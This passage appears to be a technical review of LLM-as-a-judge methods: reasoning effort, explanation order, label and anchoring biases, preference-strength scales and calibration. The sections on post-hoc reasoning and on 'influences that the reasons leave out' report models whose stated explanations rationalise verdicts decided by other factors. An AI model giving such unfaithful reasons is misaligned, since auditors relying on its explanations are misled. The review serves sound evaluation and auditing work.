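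Effort settings don't always reflect how much a model reasons. When Frohn counted tokens for a sample of calls, Gemini 3 Flash used no reasoning tokens at "low", which explains why its kappa hardly changed at that setting. It also used more at "medium" (716) than at "high" (417). A builder comparing effort levels should therefore record token counts as well as settings.

Changing the temperature affected one judge, Nano, more than any reasoning setting did. Without reasoning, Nano's kappa was 0.564 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. This is a reason to hold the temperature fixed when testing explanations, if the provider allows it.

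Extra reasoning also helps some AI judges of mathematical proofs but not others, even though careful checking should matter for proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from about 2,400 tokens to 10,400 per proof. Its agreement with the reference verdicts stayed at 84%, while the cost quadrupled. GPT-OSS-120b's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. Gemini was already reasoning at length in its default setting, so this result doesn't show that it could judge proofs as well without reasoning.

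In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams at low, medium and high effort. With the official scoring standard in the prompt, effort changed a judge's average score by at most 0.006 of full marks. The same limit applies despite the bolder title, because Lin never switched reasoning off, and GPT-5.4's kappa in Frohn's study was also flat from low effort upwards.

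Effort mattered again once Lin removed the official answers as well as the criteria. Scores rose by 0.074 of full marks, and the judges agreed with each other much less. This resembles the GPT-4o results from Yamauchi and colleagues, where explanations helped most when both the criteria and the official answers were missing. Lin had no human graders, so the evidence on accuracy comes from two extreme cases. Blank answers always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 0.990.

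More reasoning can also make a judge worse. In *OSWorld-Pro*, it improved most judgments but not those about whether a task was possible. Two of the GPT-5.6 judges generally became less accurate on that question as they reasoned more, apparently because they overestimated what was possible.

### Why the results conflict

The strength of the judge can't explain the conflict by itself. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiment, explanations made the same small judges less accurate at scoring answers separately but more accurate at choosing between two. In separate scoring, the judges' probabilities already contained useful information, and explaining removed some of it. Their choices between two answers were poor without explanations, so there was less useful information to remove.

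The type of task also matters, but its effect depends on the length of the reasoning. In RewardBench's maths and code category, where reasons should help most, reasoning mode raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy by 19 points, but a brief explanation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored answers one at a time. The models and formats differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, writing a few sentences about a solution isn't the same as checking it, and can commit the judge to a wrong first impression. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared individual cases and found that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify steps, added little to questions of factual recall, and sometimes did harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

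Nearly all of this evidence is about whether a judge should reason at all, not whether it should explain before or after scoring. Only Chiang and Lee's study and the OLMo 2 study compared score-first and explain-first judges against human grades. One found no reliable difference and the other favoured score-first. A judge that has already reasoned at length probably gains little from explaining again before its score, but none of these studies tested both orders with a reasoning mode on.

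A builder with a set of human-graded answers can run the missing test:

1. Write one prompt with the full criteria, and make score-only, score-first and explain-first versions that differ only in the output instruction.
2. Run each version with the reasoning mode off and on, at the same temperature where possible.
3. Read some raw outputs to confirm the order, and record how many reasoning tokens the judge used.
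4. Extract the score in the same way each time. If one version gets an average of five scores, the others should too.
5. Compare versions on the answers where their verdicts differ.

The last step needs more answers than people tend to expect. Suppose two versions give different pass-or-fail verdicts on 10 of 100 answers, and the explain-first version matches the human grade on 7 of those 10. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time. The explain-first version would have to match the human grade on at least 9 of the 10 to make chance an unlikely explanation.

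## Whether the explanation shows what decided the verdict

Builders also ask for explanations so that a person can audit a grade. If a judge's explanation cites a missing safety warning as the reason an answer failed, the auditor can check whether the warning is missing. But even if it is, the judge may have failed the answer for a different reason.

An explanation written before the verdict may still not show what decided it, because the explanation could be a defence of a verdict the model was already going to give.

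### Answers settled before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether five small open models had already settled on an answer before they began reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to predict each model's final yes-or-no answer from its activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) just before the reasoning began. They scored the classifier by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on three tasks, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

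An answer can be predictable without having been decided in advance, because sound reasoning might lead to the same answer every time. The researchers therefore also altered the activations during the reasoning to push each model towards the opposite answer. The answer often changed, and the reasons changed to support it. One model justified its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models deciding whether to use a software tool.

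Neither study tested judges, and written reasons do sometimes affect the result. When Cox and colleagues substituted a misleading argument, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task. *EDIT* (2026), which trains models to grade exam answers, repaired one step in the reasoning behind each wrong mark, then generated four continuations from that point. On history answers, at least one continuation reached the right mark in 22.0% of cases when the method chose the step, and in 16.6% when the step was random. An auditor can't tell from the text alone whether the reasons affected the result in a particular case.

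### Swapping the labels on two summaries

One way to find out what affects a verdict is to change something irrelevant and leave the answers alone. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with five small open judges and 1,000 pairs of summaries:

1. A language model writes two versions of a summary of the same document. Two people each checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.
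2. The judge compares the two summaries with no labels.
3. The judge compares them again with "true" labels, which credit summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older summarising program. It also compares them with the labels swapped, and with placebo badges that sound credible but carry no information.
4. In a fifth condition, the judge gives a verdict with the swapped labels, then sees the true ones and can revise it.
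5. The researchers measure how often the verdict changes. Where it stays the same, they measure how much the explanation changes.

The same model wrote both summaries in these pairs, so even the "true" labels are wrong about summary 2. The test still works because it only needs two opposite arrangements of the labels.

The judges used three prompts. One asked for a direct verdict with a brief explanation, and the other two, described below, were possible remedies. The table averages the paper's counts over the five judges. The direct prompt never produced a tie.

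| Labels | Direct: chose summary 1 | Named criteria: chose summary 1 | Named criteria: tie | Evidence first: chose summary 1 | Evidence first: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 50.6% | 14.5% | 76.3% | 5.4% | 89.3% |
| True | 92.2% | 78.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% | 88.7% |
| Swapped | 86.2% | 78.1% | 14.0% | 5.7% | 88.7% |
| Placebo | 75.8% | 57.7% | 15.8% | 5.9% | 88.6% |

With the direct prompt, adding the true labels raised the share of verdicts for summary 1 from 51% to 92%. With the labels swapped, the share was still 86%, though it should have fallen below 51% if the judges had been favouring work credited to a language model. On these averages, the presence of labels added about 39 percentage points and their content only about 3. A simpler reading than the paper's is that any labels made these judges favour summary 1, which looks like an effect of position or numbering, although the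 researchers say they randomised the order. The paper describes the swapped result as "strong anchoring" in one place and as "corrective movement" away from the label in another.

The judges still failed, because irrelevant text changed their verdicts. But the experiment is poor evidence that they favored one kind of author over another. Two judges chose summary 1 every time under both arrangements, which could hide a small preference for one kind of author.

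The fifth condition has a similar problem. After seeing the true labels, judges using the direct prompt changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Two of these judges had always chosen summary 1 with the swapped labels, so if these were the same pairs, all their revisions moved away from the summary that the true labels favoured. The judges may have treated the new message as a hint to change their verdicts. The study had no control in which they reconsidered without new labels.

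### Measuring changes in the reasons

For pairs where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues compared the explanations written with and without labels. They converted each explanation to a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(x, y)}{2}$$

Here $\cos(x, y)$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. The researchers report an average change between 0.75 and 0.81, which they take as substantial rewriting.

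Those figures are hard to believe, because the formula would put the cosine similarities between −0.50 and −0.62, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would normally have a similarity well above zero. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a threshold, which the paper also defines. In either case, the study needed to show how much the explanations change after a harmless edit to the prompt, since any edit can cause some rewriting.

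A second measure checks whether an explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other one. The score was about 0.43 for Mistral 7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B and at most 0.10 for the other three judges. Even an explanation unrelated to the labels will be closer to one of the descriptions, so without a score for explanations written with the labels hidden, 0.43 could mean that the labels had a strong influence or none.

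### Named criteria and locked evidence

The first remedy is an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It worked well with the labels hidden, when the judges called 76% of pairs ties. With the labels visible, ties fell to about 14%. The paper describes the remedy as reasoning before the verdict, but the printed prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation. The result may therefore be weak evidence about reasoning by criteria.

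The second remedy, which the researchers call Proof-Before-Preference, splits the work into stages:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the same four criteria, quoting the document or the summaries for every note. It gives no scores or verdict.
2. The notes are then locked, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The scores are added with equal weights to produce the verdict, and a one-sentence justification has to refer to the notes.

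Labels hardly affected this procedure's verdicts, and only 5% to 22% of them changed when the true labels appeared later. However, it called nearly nine pairs in ten a tie regardless of the labels, and a judge that always answered "tie" would have passed the test perfectly. Ties were mostly right for these pairs, but the paper doesn't show whether the procedure can still pick the winner when one summary is clearly better. In a separate test, the judges nearly always preferred language models' summaries to those of older programs, but those results aren't broken down by prompt.

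Locking the notes prevents the judge from rewriting its evidence to suit a verdict, but its selection of evidence can still be biased, because the prompt printed in the paper shows the labels while the judge chooses what to quote. Hiding the labels at that stage would be safer. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a shift from 51% to 92% is too large to be chance.

### A random earlier score

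Real grading systems often give the judge information about an answer's history, such as the score an earlier draft received. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

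Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only 0.03. A human marker might also take an earlier fail into account, and the judges had no indication that the score was random. The experiment therefore shows that the grades were not independent, which matters in systems that assume they are.

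The value of the earlier score sometimes made no difference. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the score "5" a probability of 0.93 without the history and practically zero with it, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarising task, however, its scores rose with the earlier score. The attempt number was in the same block of text, so the results don't separate its effect from that of the score.

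The researchers tried two remedies on that summarising task, again with GPT-4.1.

| Prompt | Average without history | Average with history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Analyse each criterion first | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning to ignore the history | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Analysing each criterion widened the gap, but only because it raised the scores given without the history. The average with the history barely changed. The reply format puts the score before the rationale, so some of the analysis may have come too late to help.

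The warning worked better on a different task. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 commercial messages into three compliance categories, sometimes after seeing a wrong earlier label. With the original prompt, the wrong label cut accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy after a wrong label was 74.4%. Leaving the history out of the prompt is more reliable than either remedy.

### Influences that the reasons leave out

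That study measured grades, so it doesn't show whether the judges' reasons mentioned the earlier score. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges' reasons mention invented labels about an answer's author or date. They gave six judges 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, swapped the labels within each pair, and counted how often the reasons mentioned the labels.

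The judges' explanations often omitted the largest influences on their choices. When the researchers swapped labels saying that one story dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, the share of pairs in which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story shifted by 71 percentage points. None of its reasons mentioned the dates. Conversely, on the factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points.

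Searching the reasons for suspicious words would therefore miss the first case and raise a false alarm in the second. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that a model may repeat a hint while relying on other reasoning, or restate it to reject it. The prompts in the label study asked for the choice before the reason, so the study doesn't show whether judges that explain first are more open about such influences.

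### Comparing judges' reasons with people's

If a judge gives the same reasons as an experienced human marker, its grades may seem easier to trust. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) tests for this similarity using 30 emails written in Chinese by American students. Seven models scored the emails from 0 to 6 and explained their scores. The table shows how well each model's scores agreed with one human rater's (quadratic weighted kappa) and the average cosine similarity between their reasons.

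| Model | Score agreement | Similarity of reasons, same score | Similarity of reasons, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.865 | 0.452 | 0.457 |
| GPT-4 | 0.827 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.804 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.716 | 0.451 | 0.581 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.657 | 0.597 | 0.610 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.632 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.436 | 0.446 | 0.421 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that the models' reasons were consistently more similar to the rater's when the scores matched. Their figures show the reverse for six of the seven models, though Gemini 2.0's last figure comes from a single essay. GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the rater's, but o1's reasons were closest to the rater's when the scores matched.

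The measure may also miss what matters in a reason. Before comparing the texts, the researchers removed all non-English characters, including any Chinese that a rater or model had quoted from the essay. They also removed the common words on a standard list, including "not", so "errors do not obscure the meaning" and "errors obscure the meaning" would look alike. Reasons from a second rater weren't available, so nobody knows how similar two people's reasons would have been.

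Matching individual points is more informative. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke experts' explanations into separate points and counted how many of them each model also raised. In one example, a user wanted adverts of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same answer as the expert. o3 identified that the other answer broke the limit and never named the product, and its explanation matched three of the expert's four points. o3-mini's explanation matched none of them and cited as strengths the chosen answer's emojis and its "Under 100 Characters" heading.

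Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. A low score is a good reason to distrust a judge on new material, where the better answer may not be the one with emojis. But the score covers only stated reasons, so a judge could list all of an expert's points and still have chosen the winner for some other reason.

### What an auditor can check

An explanation is most useful when the auditor can compare it with something else. Comparing it with the rubric can reveal a misread criterion, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a self-contradictory grade to a health answer that Han and Kim had made up. Comparing it with the graded answer can expose a false claim or an invented quotation, and RULERS automates part of that check.

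Reading the explanation alone is a poor way to catch wrong verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) showed people 390 explanations without the question or the answers. Twelve judges had written these explanations before giving their verdicts. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human one from only 2%. Most of these explanations clearly supported the wrong answer, so readers had no sign of the error.

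### Changing one fact

To test whether a stated reason affected the verdict, an auditor can edit the answer and run the judge again. Suppose the household-repair judge prefers answer A because B never says to turn off the water. The auditor could take these steps:

1. Run the original pair 20 times, half in each order, to see how stable the verdict is.
2. Add one sentence to B that says to turn off the water, and repeat the 20 runs.
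3. Go back to the original B, add a sentence of the same length that contributes nothing, and repeat them again.

If A wins 19 times at first, 6 times after the warning is added and 18 times when an empty sentence is added instead, the missing warning clearly mattered. If the empty sentence lowers A's wins as much as the warning does, the judge is probably responding to length or to the edit itself.

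If A still wins 19 times after B gains the warning, the stated reason may have had no effect, or B may have another fault that is enough to make it lose. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes the second possibility in rule-based decisions. In one case, a family is refused public housing because it has too much money and because it owns a suitable home. An explanation that mentions only the money is true, but the family would be refused again after bringing its assets under the limit. In six of the seven rule systems studied, when a request was refused for several reasons, fixing any one of them left it refused at least 96% of the time.

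The auditor should correct the faults the judge named one at a time, and then all together. If the judge's probabilities are available, they can also show when correcting a fault weakened its preference without reversing it. If A still wins after the edits have removed every difference the judge named, something it didn't name is deciding the verdict. Labels, earlier scores and the order of the answers are good things to check first.

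## Whether preference-strength labels add information

Correcting a fault in the losing answer may weaken a judge's preference without reversing it. A verdict of "A" or "B" wouldn't show that change, but a preference-strength label such as "A slightly better" might. This works only if the judge uses "much better" for verdicts that people are more likely to share, and still picks the winner about as well as it would without the labels. Most experiments have tested only how well judges pick winners.

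### What each scale does with close answers

| Scale | Labels | What the judge can do when the answers are almost equal |
|---|---|---|
| Two | A better, B better | Name a winner, however weak the reason |
| Three | The same, plus a tie | Call a tie, which discards any slight preference |
| Four | Much or slightly better, each way | Name a winner but mark the difference as small |
| Five | The same four, plus a tie | Choose between a tie and a slight preference |
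| Six | Much, clearly or slightly better, each way | Name a winner and choose one of three strengths |

When a judge has to name a winner and can't tell the answers apart, it often chooses based on their order. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 models compare pieces of advice about personal conflicts, using the four-label scale. When the order was reversed, the average judge kept the same winner only 49% of the time, about as often as if it had picked at random. GPT-4-Turbo chose whichever answer came first in both orders for 59% of pairs, and whichever came second for 2.5%. People also found such pairs hard, and agreed with each other only 52% of the time.

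A tie label avoids those forced guesses, but judges and people may differ on how close two answers must be to count as a tie. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, compared eight judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. People called about 40% of the comparisons ties. The judges scored both answers in both orders, and 13% to 47% of their results were ties, depending on the judge. The judges matched the human vote on 43.8% to 48.5% of comparisons with ties included, and on 71.9% to 77.5% of those where both the judge and the person picked a winner.

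A judge's ties can be informative. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed the scores GPT-4.1-nano gave to 480 answers, using GPT-5's scores as the standard. When GPT-4.1-nano gave two answers the same score, GPT-5's preferences were split almost evenly (52.5% to 47.5%), so the tied scores held almost no information that a forced choice could have used. In a smaller set of answers to the same questions, the judge tied 86% of pairs from a system and its clone, but only 10% of pairs where one answer was deliberately unhelpful.

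### When the two orders disagree

Strength labels could help most when a judge picks a different winner after the two responses swap order. Suppose "A much better" counts as +2, "A slightly better" as +1, a tie as 0, "B slightly better" as −1 and "B much better" as −2. If the judge gives "A much better" in one order and "B slightly better" in the other, the sum is +1 and A wins. With only "A better" and "B better" as labels, the two verdicts would cancel out.

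The choice of these numbers can decide the result. Arena-Hard counts a strong verdict as six wins, a slight one as two, and a tie as one win for each side. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule. Suppose three judgments are "A much better", "B slightly better" and "B slightly better". B wins 2 to 1 if strength is ignored, A and B tie under the +2 coding, and A wins 6 to 4 under Arena-Hard's rule.

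Wang, Zhang and Choi showed that some accuracy can be recovered from contradictory verdicts. They added up Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities for three labels across both orders, which raised its accuracy on RewardBench by 16.4 percentage points. A conflicting pair already earns half a point as a tie and can gain at most another half, so the two orders must have disagreed on at least roughly a third of the pairs. GPT-4o had less room to improve, and the same change raised its accuracy from 88.1% to 88.4% with explanations and from 89.3% to 90.3% without.

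That result relies on probabilities the user may not be able to see, and none of the three labels expresses strength. Another of their experiments is closer to the +2 and −1 example. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 9 in one prompt, and the researchers added the score gaps from the two orders. The table compares this method's accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, with that of two-label verdicts, where conflicting verdicts count as a tie.

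| Judge | Two labels, with explanation | Score gaps, with explanation | Two labels, no explanation | Score gaps, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 86.7 | 89.7 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 71.7 | 58.9 | 75.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3 | 67.3 | 53.8 | 68.9 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 59.6 | 71.0 | 48.2 | 68.7 |

Using the score gaps helped all three small judges but lowered GPT-4o's performance by about two points. Preference strength probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because scoring each answer may itself help a small judge compare them. Still, the method is worth trying with a judge that often contradicts itself. A judge as consistent as GPT-4o has few contradictions to resolve, so the change of format may do more harm than good.

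### Two, three and five labels on single pairs

Wang, Zhang and Choi also varied the number of labels directly. They used the +2 to −2 coding, mixed the judge's label probabilities from the two orders and took the mean. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | RewardBench, two labels | Three | Five | MT-Bench, two labels | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 88.6 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 84.7 |
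| GPT-4o, no explanation | 90.5 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with explanation | 74.2 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no explanation | 68.6 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Llama got worse with every extra label, and without an explanation it lost 10 to 12 points going from two labels to five. GPT-4o barely changed on RewardBench. The researchers conclude that two labels work best overall, which is fair if the aim is to pick the winner of each pair.

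However, accuracy doesn't reflect preference strength, because "A slightly better" and "A much better" earn the same point when A is the right answer. Squared error compares the judge's forecast with the share of people who preferred each answer. On MT-Bench, where it covers the pairs people disagreed on, the error for GPT-4o without explanations fell from 0.101 with two labels to 0.097 with three and 0.087 with five. Llama's error rose from 0.135 to 0.153, and GPT-4o's also rose on RewardBench, where one answer is always right.

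Even squared error doesn't fully test the strength labels, because of how the researchers calculate the forecast. If $S$ is the coded verdict, with its probabilities mixed across both orders, the forecast is

$$f = \frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{\mathbb{E}|S| + \sigma(S)}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. It runs from −1 for B to 1 for A. A judge that is certain of "A slightly better" in both orders gets 1/(1 + 0) = 1, and one that is certain of "A much better" gets 2/(2 + 0) = 1. Strength affects the forecast only when the judge is uncertain or contradicts itself. For the +2 and −1 example, $f$ is 0.5/(1.5 + 1.5), or about 0.17, which is equivalent to a 58% chance that A is better. These results therefore show what happens to a judge's choices when it has more labels to pick from, but they can't settle whether people agree with "much better" more often than with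 "slightly better".

### How a less accurate scale can rank models better

Arena-Hard's developers wanted to rank chatbots, and a ranking averages hundreds of verdicts. Random errors on individual pairs mostly cancel, so the important thing is how far the average verdict is from zero compared with how much the verdicts vary. If $\mu$ is the average coded verdict and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the average is two standard errors from zero after about

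$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

comparisons. Suppose one chatbot's answers are all a little better than another's. The table shows three invented judges, with verdicts from the better chatbot's point of view and the two-label verdicts coded as +1 and −1.

| | Two labels | Five labels, useful strengths | Five labels, poor strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | – | 25% | 18% |
| Better or slightly better | 60% | 30% | 37% |
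| Tie | – | 5% | 5% |
| Worse or slightly worse | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Much worse | – | 5% | 15% |
| Average verdict | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Comparisons needed | 96 | 57 | 236 |

Both five-label judges pick the right answer less often than the two-label judge. The first still needs far fewer comparisons, because it uses "much" mostly when it is right. The second uses "much" almost as often when it is wrong, so giving that label extra weight mainly adds noise. If the user counted only wins, ties and losses, either five-label judge would need 165 comparisons. Whether a strength scale helps a ranking therefore depends on how much more often the judge uses strong labels when it is right than when it is wrong, which accuracy on single pairs doesn't measure.

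### The controlled comparison of benchmarks

Arena-Hard's rankings match Chatbot Arena's better than AlpacaEval's do, but AlpacaEval, an older benchmark, uses different questions and different labels. Its judge chooses between two labels. Gao and colleagues separated the effects of questions and labels by having 12 judges compare the same 18 chatbots on each benchmark's questions, with two labels and with five. They then measured how well each resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes.

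Arena-Hard's questions were better than AlpacaEval's, but its five labels were mostly no better than two. When the judges compared every pair of chatbots, five labels gave a worse ranking than two for 9 of the 12 judges on Arena-Hard's questions and for 11 of the 12 on AlpacaEval's. The table shows rank correlations for six of the judges on Arena-Hard's questions. The last two columns show the results when the judges compared each chatbot only with a fixed baseline, as Arena-Hard does.

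| Judge | All pairs, two labels | All pairs, five labels | Baseline only, two labels | Baseline only, five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.889 |
| GPT-4o | 0.944 | 0.922 | 0.953 | 0.915 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.934 | 0.841 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.841 | 0.924 | 0.721 | 0.903 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.810 | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.666 | 0.309 | 0.627 | 0.255 |

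GPT-4-Turbo's small advantage with five labels amounts to about four fewer swaps between neighbours in a list of 18, and it disappears in the baseline version. Qwen 2.5 72B is a real exception because it gains a lot in both versions on these questions. I expect its strong labels to be unusually well placed, but the study doesn't examine them.

The design may be somewhat unfair to five labels. The researchers substituted a random verdict when a judge's reply contained no usable one, which penalises any scale that a weak model finds hard to use. The judges also wrote very little, whereas Arena-Hard's prompt makes the judge answer the question itself and explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. The results are still a serious problem for the claim that strength labels separate models better, because even GPT-4o, which should have had no trouble with the format, did worse with five labels.

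Using five labels also made the result depend more on how the researchers combined the verdicts. With GPT-4-Turbo and a fixed baseline, the two-label correlation was 0.928 using a Bradley-Terry model and 0.926 using a simple win rate. With five labels, the correlations were 0.889 and 0.792.

### Judges that use strong labels too freely

The Language Model Council is an earlier attempt to choose a scale by experiment. Before their main study in 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested different sets of labels and temperatures on three answers to one dilemma, two competitive and one deliberately generic. Each judge saw every pair ten times in each order, half of those times with a slightly reworded prompt. The researchers measured how often the judge repeated its verdict and how often it picked the same winner when the order was reversed. They chose four labels with no tie option, at temperature 0.

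Three answers are limited evidence for choosing a scale, and the order test ignored preference strength. A judge counted as consistent if it gave "A much better" in one order and "A slightly better" in the other. A judge that added "much" at random could therefore have scored perfectly on that test.

In the main study, each of the 20 models judged the others' answers to 100 dilemmas, and a strong verdict counted as three wins. A judge separated a pair of models if the confidence intervals of their scores didn't overlap. Judges that gave more strong verdicts tended to separate fewer pairs. Claude 3 Opus gave strong verdicts only 0.1% of the time, so it was in effect using two labels, yet it separated 72.6% of pairs, the second-highest figure. This pattern doesn't prove that the strong labels made the scores noisier, because weaker judges may simply have used those labels more.

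Averaging strengths across the whole council didn't help much either. When the researchers coded the 20 verdicts on each comparison from +2 to −2 and took the rounded mean, the council separated 74.7% of pairs, compared with 73.7% when they used the most common verdict. But with averaging, the council kept the same winner after a swap less often, 68.5% of the time instead of 75.3%.

### From score gaps to win probabilities

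A builder can check how often people agree with "slightly" and "much" judgments, rather than deciding in advance that "much" is worth two or three times as much as "slightly". Kargi and Salinas did this with numerical gaps. They had judges score both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, then averaged the differences over the criteria and both answer orders. When the judge and the person both named a winner, they agreed 53% of the time for the smallest gaps and 85% for gaps above four points. This is the most direct evidence that a judge's stated strength can be informative.

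The researchers turned each gap $s$ into a probability that A wins:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

$\beta$ was estimated from human votes, excluding every vote on the chatbot being rated. For Qwen3-32B it was about 0.5, so a one-point gap in A's favor gives A a 62% chance of winning, and a four-point gap gives it an 88% chance. The usual Bradley-Terry model was then fitted to these probabilities instead of to wins, ties and losses.

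Across 55 chatbots, this cut the average error in the ratings from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points. A 100-point Elo lead predicts winning about 64% of comparisons. The order of the chatbots hardly changed, with rank correlations moving by at most 0.012. The judges had already ranked the chatbots fairly well but had overstated the gaps between strong and weak ones.

Most of that improvement didn't depend on the gaps. In a separate test, the researchers gave every win a probability of 0.75, whatever the gap, and the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the gap-based method. The correction works by making the judge less confident, which doesn't require knowing which wins were narrow. For example, if people prefer one chatbot 70% of the time and a judge prefers it 90% of the time, the judge's verdicts imply a lead of about 382 Elo points. Counting each win as 0.75 and each loss as 0.25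 gives an average of 0.70 and a lead of 147 points, which matches people's preferences.

The researchers chose a confidence level of 0.75 after seeing the results, which a builder rating a new chatbot couldn't do. The error was 27.0 points at 0.65 and 35.4 at 0.95. The main practical advantage of the gap-based method may be that it finds a suitable level from human votes on other chatbots.

The method also depends on the gaps being informative. On a set of French conversations, the gaps from two Qwen judges hardly predicted whether people would agree with them. The method reduced the average error in their ratings but lowered the rank correlation from 0.845 to 0.660 for one judge and from 0.808 to 0.577 for the other. The second judge had picked a different winner in 46.8% of comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped, a warning sign that can be detected without human votes.

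Sood is more sceptical about gaps in general and argues that judges are better at ordering answers than at measuring the distance between them. The scores in that study did measure distance poorly, since 61% of them were exactly 0.85. But the evidence that the judge ordered answers well is also weak. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the 26 pairs of answers to the same question that it didn't rate as tied. It agreed on all 18 pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer, but on only four of the other eight.

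The same calibration should work for labels, though Kargi and Salinas tested only scores. A builder could collect human votes on pairs the judge has already compared in both orders, and measure how often people agree with each label. With 200 votes per label, each estimate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If people agree with "much better" 85% of the time and "slightly better" 60% of the time, the builder can use those figures directly in the ranking model. If the figures are 72% and 70%, the builder can merge the two labels and lose almost no information.

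### Strength labels in training

Strength labels can also help to train a reward model, which learns to score answers so that another model can be trained to earn high scores. The usual training data records only which of two answers people preferred. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta also asked people how strongly they preferred it and added a margin to the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

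Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. Suppose the model already scores the chosen answer one point higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, the push to widen that gap is 0.27 with no margin and 0.50 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes harder to separate answers that people found very different.

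Meta reported that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, mainly on pairs with a clear difference. A larger margin further improved accuracy on those pairs but reduced it on pairs of similar answers.

Other researchers have replaced the win-or-loss label with a tie or a graded preference, an approach that Kargi and Salinas describe as closely related to theirs. The two methods treat weak preferences differently. With a margin of zero, the loss keeps falling as the gap between two similar answers grows, so training keeps pushing them apart. If the target is instead a 60% chance that the chosen answer is better, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.41 and rises if the gap widens further.

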